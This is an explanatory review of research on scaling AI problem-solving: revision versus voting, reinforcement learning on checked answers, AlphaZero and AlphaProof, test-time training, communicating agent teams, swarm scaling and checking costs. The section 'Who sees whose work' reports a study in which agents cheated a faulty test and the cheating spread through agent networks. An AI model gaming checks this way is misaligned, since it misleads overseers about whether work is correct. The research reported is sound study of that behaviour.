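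One example asks what shape the equation (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10 describes. The right answer is an ellipse, but the equation looks much like a circle's. Among 61 independent attempts, "circle" received 34 votes and "ellipse" 27. In the new method, one solution still gave "circle" after two revisions. The third revision corrected this to "ellipse", the shape its own algebra described, and the fourth left the text unchanged. The final vote was 13 to 5 for the ellipse.

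Over whole benchmarks, the new method did not beat voting at equal computation. With a small mathematics model, the two were about equally accurate on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and voting was ahead by up to 7.3 percentage points on the other two. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, both reached about 84.6%. Voting used about 97 independent answers per problem, while the new method used about 16 because it spent much of its computation on revisions.

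On a sample of these problems, the new method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting. But when both had the same time limit instead of the same amount of computation, they were equally accurate and voting used less than half as much computation.

Most of the method's own gain came from starting again. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5 points, while replacing finished solutions with fresh ones added 3 to 6. A version that revised four solutions but never replaced them reached only 81.5% on MATH500. Another version kept rewriting its solutions with some randomness until the budget ran out, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

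Bilal and colleagues could largely predict which approach would do better from the model's net repair rate, the share of revisions that fixed an answer minus the share that broke one. Their method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points when this rate was above 0.25%, but trailed it by an average of 8.7 points when the rate was negative. Developers could therefore measure this rate on a few problems with known answers before deciding how to spend a large budget.

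The models in these experiments were small, and Bilal and colleagues turned off extended reasoning. Frontier models can already revise their work within a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain less from parallel sampling, and that splitting a compute budget among several attempts helps only when each attempt gets enough to make real progress.

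## Whether training on past attempts creates new skill

Training a model on its past attempts changes the model, so what it learns from one problem can help with the next, whereas revising an old attempt only gives it better material to work with. Patel's forecast depends on such training creating new abilities, not just making the model succeed more often at problems it can already sometimes solve.

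### How a model learns from checked answers

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, for example 64.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
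4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with a positive score become more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

If 16 of the 64 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, it scores +7.9, so a rare success has a strong influence. But if all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the weights stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a group of attempts is useful only if its rewards differ.

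On a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 64 attempts includes a success is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. Even with 20 such groups over the training run, the chance of at least one correct answer is only about 12%. The model may still improve on the problem indirectly, by training on easier ones that need similar skills.

Some versions of the method learn even when every attempt fails. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average reward. Training on a group of failures then makes those attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. This guidance is weak because it steers the model away from some wrong answers without pointing to a right one.

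### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the largest base model's coverage was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's with 128 attempts.

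In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while coverage with 256 attempts fell steadily. Both can happen if training concentrates on what already works. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. Average success with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 40%, but coverage with 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

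Yue and colleagues found that the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved on a 2024 AIME contest. For two sample problems, the base model gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They concluded that training had made existing reasoning easier to find without adding new kinds of reasoning. Learning to imitate solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did raise coverage at every number of attempts.

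Wen and colleagues object that base models reach many right answers by luck. They counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and an AI judge accepted its reasoning. On this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. But the judge was poor at finding faulty reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, the same judge accepted 90% of a set of correct solutions and 92% of copies with one number in the middle altered.

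Luck also cannot explain the programming results, because guessing rarely works there. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school math problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

### Longer training

Another objection is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. The chip company NVIDIA used a method called ProRL to train a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported new reasoning patterns. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both solved another 2,388.

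The results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the base model on 12%, but both solved every instance when allowed 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt to the base model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model led 40% to 30%. ProRL led on three other tasks at every number of attempts tested, so longer training did expand what the model could solve in some cases.

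*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first concentrates on familiar solutions, which can reduce coverage, and later explores less likely ones, which can expand it. This would explain why short and long runs give different results. However, more training does not always increase coverage. Wu and colleagues saw coverage on two benchmarks rise partway through a run and end below where it started.

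### Gains that the average hides

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that falling coverage can hide new abilities. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, because a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts still has about a 46% chance of failing all 256.

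Their second experiment is more convincing. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the training software updated it only when all eight attempts had failed. Coverage with 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the model can probably already solve the problem within 256, so training on it adds almost nothing to coverage.

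A refined version of this method solved 19 of 30 problems from a 2025 AIME contest within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model. On another benchmark it kept coverage at the base model's 78.5%, while ordinary training lowered it to 68.7%. On most benchmarks, however, its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than that of the best standard method. A company that wants a reliable assistant might therefore choose a different training method than a mathematician who can run thousands of attempts at an open problem.

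Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, also found that training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but that long training on them made it forget easier ones. They reproduced this with a small network that classified images of handwritten digits. When they trained it on digits that had been rare in its earlier training, coverage rose, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. They suggest that long training looks better on unfamiliar puzzles because the model has less to forget there, while in mathematics the losses can hide the gains.

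### New combinations of old skills

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that two measurements of the base model help predict what training will do: how often the model produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each necessary step when given that step alone. If the model already produces complete solutions, training mainly makes them more frequent. If it can do the steps but seldom combines them, training may teach it to combine them.

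Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), and the ability to combine functions carried over to new settings. This is a new skill in an ordinary sense, even though the models already knew the individual functions.

In Qu's own experiments with three small models, however, some models that could perform every step still made no progress because they never produced a complete solution during training. After training on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning led to large gains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar benefit from teaching the parts first. A small Llama model trained this way and then with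 reinforcement learning scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% from imitating worked examples of the combined task.

Studies of models' internals have not settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that were inactive early in training and became important to reasoning by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true because the studies examined different things.

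People disagree partly about what counts as "new". A model that gives every possible text some probability could already produce any solution, but raising its chance of success from negligible to usable gives it a new ability in practice. The experiments suggest that training mostly improves what a model can already do, but can also extend what it can do when useful feedback is available. They used small models and a narrow range of tasks, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

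### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a system surpassing human experts through practice. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, beginning with random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A tree search guided by the network then explored about 800 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice.

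Training adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, and that search supplied better moves for the next round of training. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

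Search remained important after training. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every loss.

AlphaZero had several advantages that language models usually lack. When two copies of a program play Go, one wins, so even a beginner gets useful feedback, and the opponent improves along with the player. A model attempting a very hard mathematics problem gets no such feedback until it first succeeds. The rules of a game also determine the winner without error, and a computer can generate as many new games as it needs. For language tasks, someone has to supply the problems, and the checker may be wrong. Language models also face a harder search, because a chess position typically allows a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary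 of tens of thousands or more.

AlphaProof, a later Google DeepMind system, recreated some of these advantages for mathematics. It wrote its proofs in Lean, which could check them reliably. To give it enough practice, the developers used a language model to turn about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on its successful attempts.

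At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned enough points for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them while it worked on the originals. It could therefore learn from its successes on the variations before it could solve the originals.

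### Training during a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to open problems with a method called TTT-Discover. AlphaEvolve shows a model its earlier attempts, but TTT-Discover also changes the model's weights. The model makes 512 attempts, the software scores them and adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats 50 times. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs about $500.

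Each round contains eight groups of 64 attempts, and each group starts from a different earlier solution. The method favors starting points that have led to one excellent result over those with good average results. Training also gives the best attempts exponentially more weight, because a single record-breaking solution is enough.

The scores give credit for partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail grade. One problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs too often. A better split gives a tighter upper bound on a mathematical constant. Other tasks were to speed up kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model.

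| Task | Best human result | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
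| MLA kernel on an AMD chip (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

Training on past attempts helped most on the kernels. For TriMul, the program from independent attempts took almost four times as long to run as the best human program, while TTT-Discover's beat the human program by 15%. The contest's organizers said the winning program used much the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts alone beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve.

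TTT-Discover did not always set a record. AlphaEvolve had a better result on the second inequality, and the best human MLA kernel was about as fast as TTT-Discover's. The comparison with independent attempts also doesn't separate the effect of training the model from the effect of building on earlier solutions, because TTT-Discover does both.

More training on one problem can also make the results worse. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) studied programming tasks with detailed scores and found that one or two training steps worked best. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes an approach that uses less compute because it trains only the small model that suggests changes, not the larger model that writes the solutions.

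### Practice or imitation

Developers can also train a model to imitate successful solutions, without showing it which of its own attempts fail. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, proved that practice with a checker can have a growing advantage over imitation. They gave a solution more credit the earlier it reached the right answer within a limit of H tokens. With n training examples, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the best achievable result is

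imitation: at least H/√n in the worst case

practice with a checker: at most H/n

If the number of examples, n, grows with the token limit, H, so that n = H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays constant. Successful solutions can differ greatly in length and style, and a model that imitates all of them also learns the inefficient ones. A checker lets training favor the attempts that succeed sooner.

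The proof applies to base models whose attempts vary widely and have a reasonable chance of scoring above the model's average. In experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of using a checker grew with computation, as predicted.

Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation expanded coverage is consistent with this, because their model imitated a much stronger one, while the proof assumes that the solutions to imitate come from a source fairly close to the base model. Imitating a stronger teacher can add skills that practice might take very long to find, but there may be no such teacher at the frontier of human knowledge.

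### How fast the gains grow with computation

Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs far more extra computation than longer reasoning does to produce the same improvement. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart that included o3 showed a similar pattern.

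Ord also estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to total training computation because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as the earlier stage of learning to predict text, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

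In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates the benefit of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher than its presumed base model on hard MATH problems. Six of those points came from better reasoning with the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gains on two other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens, but users have to pay for them on every query.

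In the comments on a forum copy of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), one reader objected that training also raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping, so an older model might never match GPT-5, however long it worked on a problem. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning productive, and said that most of training's benefit came from this. Another commenter expected the scaling to be poor but less extreme than Ord's estimate, and guessed that a GPT-sized step would take about 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much.

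These estimates rely heavily on a few charts from one company, and on benchmarks where scores cannot exceed 100%. Models have improved greatly since Ord wrote in October 2025, but we cannot tell from their scores alone how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better data, larger base models or longer reasoning.

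## Whether agents that share findings beat agents that work alone

Agents that work on a problem at the same time can share what they learn without retraining. If one finds an approach that works, the others can switch to it within minutes. But reading one another's messages uses tokens, and the agents may all end up pursuing the same bad idea. To measure the net effect, researchers usually compare k communicating agents with the best of k separate ones. Comparing the team with one agent that works much longer can give a different answer.

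### How sharing shortens a search

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, explain the advantage of sharing with a simple model. A task needs m improvements, one after another, and a checker confirms each of them. Let X_ij be the time that agent i would need to find improvement j. Separate agents succeed when the fastest of them has found all m improvements on its own. Communicating agents share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, and then they all look for the next:

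separate agents: T = minᵢ (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

communicating agents: T = minᵢ X_i1 + minᵢ X_i2 + … + minᵢ X_im

Agents that share findings never take longer than the fastest of the same number of agents working alone, and they can take much less time. Suppose a task needs ten improvements, an agent takes one day on average to find each, and its chance of success is the same at every moment. If five agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes within four days is about 4%. If they share their findings, the chance that they finish in that time is 99.5%.

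The model assumes that sharing has no overhead and that the agents keep searching independently after each exchange. If the five agents search so similarly that they amount to only two independent searchers, their chance of finishing in four days falls to 28%. If the task has only one step that a checker can confirm, the agents have nothing to share along the way, so they do no better than agents working alone.

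### A test with unfamiliar games

Park and colleagues tested whether sharing findings helps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and players have to work out the rules, the goal and what the controls do. The researchers ran teams of three and five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games. The agents had no leader or assigned roles, but they shared a log of results and failures. The researchers told them to start with different approaches, to adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better, and to keep some variation of their own even then.

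A team of three communicating agents solved 4.6% of the games on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. With five agents, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. The researchers calculated that it would take 13 separate agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five, or between four and seven separate agents per team member.

These multipliers depend on very few games. Teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games, and two of the other four account for most of their lead. The figure of 33 also could have changed with a single attempt. Park and colleagues estimated the success of separate agents from 64 attempts at each game, and on two games only one of the 64 succeeded. If one of those two attempts had failed, matching the team would have taken all 64 agents by the same calculation. One more success on either game would have lowered the figure to 26.

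The best evidence for sharing comes from a game called LP85, which 13 of 20 five-agent teams finished but none of 64 agents working alone did. Sharing also made individual agents better. The average member of a five-agent team scored as well as the best of five agents working alone on a measure of how few moves an agent needs compared with a first-time human player. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so the low success rates reflect the model Park and colleagues chose.

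### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues also gave teams two optimization problems. In the first, agents write a program that packs polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. Its score is the average share of the rectangle that the shapes fill across 70 hidden test cases. In the second, agents build a program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy, in as small a file as possible.

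| Task | Agents and time limit | Best separate agent | Best communicating team | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing (higher is better) | Sonnet 4.6, teams of 3, 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing (higher is better) | Sonnet 4.6, teams of 4, up to 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Packing (higher is better) | Opus 4.6, teams of 4, up to 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Digit classifier (bytes, lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol, team of 4, 96 hours | 3,160 | 1,957 | 2,461 |

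The three-hour packing experiment is the fairest of these comparisons because its 20 teams of three and 60 separate agents used the same number of agent-hours. The table gives the best run of each kind, which suits a search for records but does not show how well a typical team performs. Luck also matters a lot. The best three-hour team beat both groups of 72-hour teams, probably because each of those groups contained only two teams.

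The winning packing run went much as the model predicts. One agent noticed that placing every piece as low as possible left gaps that later pieces could not fill, and suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares. Its program was slow, and the score barely changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares too.

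On the digit problem, one agent saved space by applying the same small set of filters nine times in a row, and the other three adopted this design within ten minutes. The final program combined two lines of work, one of which had already fallen behind and could not have won by itself.

The human result on this problem is a weak standard. Park and colleagues produced the 2,461-byte file by compressing an existing open-source model, and specialists had not competed to beat it. The winning program scored 99.41%, barely above the threshold. Its accuracy on new images might be slightly lower, because the agents could have their programs tested repeatedly on the same hidden images.

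### Small budgets and missing feedback

Coordination uses up part of a team's budget, and when the budget is small, the benefits don't make up for it. On the games, separate agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit problem the team trailed for the first hour. Park and colleagues also gave each member of a five-agent team a fifth of the usual moves, so that the whole team had as many as a single agent. The team then did worse than the single agent on both games they tested.

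Sharing also helped less when agents could not measure their progress. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents attempt 89 tasks by typing commands, and the official checker runs only after they finish. Some tasks include partial tests, but these can miss important requirements. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two succeeded on 60.7%. When two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4%.

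Park and colleagues ran only a few trials, so the gap between 60.7% and 62.4% means little. The comparison also favors the separate agents, because they are scored on coverage, while the team submits only one result. So someone who can't tell which of two results is right might well prefer the team.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. The researchers gave every system the same tools, instructions and amount of computation, so a group could not score higher just by using more computation. They found that extra agents improve results when the way they coordinate suits the task and worsen them when it doesn't. According to Park and colleagues' summary, groups gain most on tasks that divide into parts, and the gains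 shrink as the underlying model gets better at the task.

Searching for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't stop another from finding a different one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search of 15 open-source software projects. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

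The group's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the separate agents were told to search only the core of each project. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core, and within it the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The group's real advantage was that its agents could choose where to look. They also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company could find more by running both.

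Anthropic then had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, in which the parts have to fit together. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished game. The decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, and naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

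Agents can also fail to use information that is divided among them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favored the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

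The best group size also depends on whether the goal is to minimize tokens per agent or total tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, but total token use kept rising as the groups grew.

### Ten agents or one agent for longer

Toby Ord's post *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark summarizes, compares a swarm of agents with a single agent that uses more tokens. Suppose that n agents with T tokens each perform as well as one agent with n^λ · T tokens. If λ is 1, no effort is wasted, and if it is 0, extra agents add nothing. Ord estimates that ten agents perform as well as one agent with three to five times the tokens, which puts λ between log₁₀ 3 and log₁₀ 5, or about 0.5 to 0.7. Economists use a similar exponent for teams of people and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter.

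Rearranging the formula gives the speed and cost of a swarm. To match one agent, a swarm of n agents needs

time: n^(−λ) times as long

total tokens: n^(1−λ) times as many

In Ord's example, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent but only half as many each, so in theory they could finish in half the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Ten agents would finish in a third to a fifth of the time and use two to three times as many tokens. A swarm therefore makes sense only when finishing sooner is worth the extra tokens.

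Very long tasks may be an exception. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and beyond that it has to rely on summaries of its earlier work. In a forum comment, Ord guesses that a single agent would then gain less from extra tokens, so a swarm might become competitive. But the agents in a swarm also have to read summaries of one another's work, so they lose some detail from the start.

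Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several agents divide up a research question, outperformed a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens, and adds that a single agent of that time could not have used that many well.

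Park and colleagues compare a team with separate agents, which all have to repeat the same early work, while Ord compares a swarm with a single agent that keeps building on its own work. By Ord's formula, five agents do only about as well as one agent given two to three times the tokens. The two main results seem to conflict, but both could hold for the same team, since even 33 separate agents may achieve less than one agent that works three times as long.

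On two of the 25 games, Park and colleagues gave a single agent as many moves as a team of five communicating agents. The single agent never finished either game, while the team finished LP85 in 65% of its trials and the other game in 15%. However, the researchers had chosen these two games because communication helped on them. The test also equalized moves but not tokens, and across all 25 games the teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents.

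### From a hundred agents to a billion

Naam uses two charts to criticize forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The first compares the measured and assumed gains from running up to 100 agents in parallel. The second extends both curves to a billion agents, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those on the extended measured curve. Both charts divide each curve by its own gain from one to ten agents, so they compare the curves' shapes, not their sizes.

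At a billion agents, the result depends almost entirely on which formula someone fits to the smaller numbers. Consider three curves that all gain one unit between one and ten agents:

| How the gain grows | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, as 1 − 1/n | 1.1 units | 1.1 units |
| With the logarithm of n | 2 units | 9 units |
| With the square root of n | 4.2 units | about 14,600 units |

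Careful experiments with up to 100 agents could tell these curves apart, but could not show that any of them continues for another seven powers of ten. Growth could slow once the agents run out of different ideas, or speed up if better methods of coordination become worthwhile in very large groups. Extrapolating from Park's results is unreliable in the other direction. Park found that a team of three matched 13 separate agents and a team of five matched 33. A power law through those two points would make 10,000 communicating agents equal to about 35 million separate ones, which is not credible either.

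Ord and Naam also use different units. Ord measures gains in equivalent tokens, and Naam measures them in the ability to solve harder problems. On many benchmarks, each tenfold increase in tokens adds a roughly constant number of points, as in OpenAI's charts for o1. Where this holds, each tenfold increase in agents adds about 50% to 70% of that number. The same swarm's gains would then follow a steep power law when measured in tokens and a flat logarithmic curve when measured in points, which may be why Ord finds the evidence worrying and Naam finds it reassuring.

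Naam's charts are good evidence against assuming that a million agents are anywhere near a million times as useful as one, but they don't establish a limit on how useful adding agents can be. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem don't show how usefulness grows with the number of agents either, because nobody has published results for 100 agents, or for one agent with far more time, on the same problem.

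The structure of the work gives a better reason to expect a limit. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. When an agent runs out of steps it can start, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready. Chai fitted the graphs to records of two real searches by AI agents, one for a way to train a language model and one for a way to train an image generator.

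A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the time per step rises from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to finish everything. Any number of agents would still need about 94 units, because that is how long it takes to complete a chain of 17 steps. A swarm can therefore finish at most about 30 times faster than one agent, and most of a million agents would have nothing to do.

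Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best step, and the two measures can rank swarms differently. About five in six early variations improve on the step they started from, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. Even so, the best result in both real searches was more than 90% of the way down, so a swarm that spreads out over the early steps can finish many steps without getting near it. However, a simulated graph has a fixed number of steps, while a larger swarm of real researchers might think of directions that a smaller one would miss.

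### Who sees whose work

A swarm's designers also have to decide which agents can read one another's work. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) compares several arrangements while keeping the agents, their first answers, the questions and the amount of discussion the same. Accuracy rose most when every agent could communicate with every other, or when the agents formed a hierarchy. It rose more gradually when they were connected in a ring or had only a few links each.

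More links between agents help as long as the work that spreads through them is good. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a flaw in the test that checked the agents' programs let them pass by cheating. Each agent, in one of 12 networks of 256, saw the latest code from six neighbors over five rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

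Agents cheated more often when the links were random (34%) than when an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another (26%). The experiment was too small to confirm this difference, though it would make sense because random links carry an idea across a network faster. Agents almost never cheated when they had no earlier work to look at. When they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, even though nobody had shown them how. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

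The two studies are compatible, because agents tend to copy whatever seems to be working. When the checker is sound, they are usually copying a better solution, so it helps if the solution spreads quickly. But a faulty checker may accept a program that passes through a trick, and that one program can then mislead hundreds of agents.

Copies of one model can also make the same choice without seeing one another's work. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Mixing different models might add variety, but Park and colleagues cite evidence that a mixed team can do worse than its best member, even when the others know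 which member is best.

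## What the attempts and the checking cost

Adding attempts or agents raises the cost of both producing the work and checking whether it is right. In many fields checking costs much more than producing, so cheaper AI barely reduces the total.

### The cost of one success

Suppose an attempt costs a dollars, checking it costs c dollars, and every attempt has the same chance p of being right. If the checker makes no mistakes and the system stops at the first success, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so

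expected cost per success = (a + c) / p

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the system needs 100 attempts on average. If an attempt costs $5 and an automatic check costs $0.10, a success costs $5.10 / 0.01 = $510 on average. If an expert has to read each attempt instead, and that takes $2,000 of their time, a success costs $2,005 / 0.01 = $200,500. Making the attempts free would reduce the cost of a success to $10 with automatic checking, but only to $200,000 with expert checking.

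A single search can cost much more than the average. With the ten-cent check, reaching a 95% chance of success takes 299 attempts, or about $1,525. Sampling in parallel also removes the saving from stopping early, because a batch of 300 attempts costs $1,530 even if the third one is right.

### A cheap filter before the expert

A cheap automatic filter can reduce the number of attempts an expert has to read. If the filter costs b per attempt, accepts a share t of right attempts and has a false acceptance rate of f, it passes on a share s = pt + (1 − p)f of all attempts. The cost per success becomes

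(a + b + s·c) / (p·t)

The table applies this to the $5 attempts, with a ten-cent filter and a $2,000 expert who makes no mistakes.

| Filter | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Expert readings per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 100 | $200,500 |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 23 | about $46,600 |
| Moderate | 90% | 2% | 3.2 | about $7,000 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 1.2 | about $3,400 |

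The strict filter is the cheapest, even though it rejects half of the right attempts, because finding another right attempt costs about $510 and each unnecessary reading by the expert costs $2,000. Even a perfect filter could not bring the total below $2,510, because the expert still has to read the right attempt.

If the expert reads every attempt that passes, false acceptances only waste money. Without the expert, most of the final answers from the moderate filter would be wrong. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice. A filter that accepts half of all correct attempts might still reject every correct attempt at one problem, for instance because the solution has an unusual form. The search would then continue until the money ran out.

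### The bill for Navier–Stokes

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem in 88 hours. The internal model they used has no public price, but OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens would cost roughly $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. OpenAI charges half as much for batch jobs, which would bring the total to $3.25 million.

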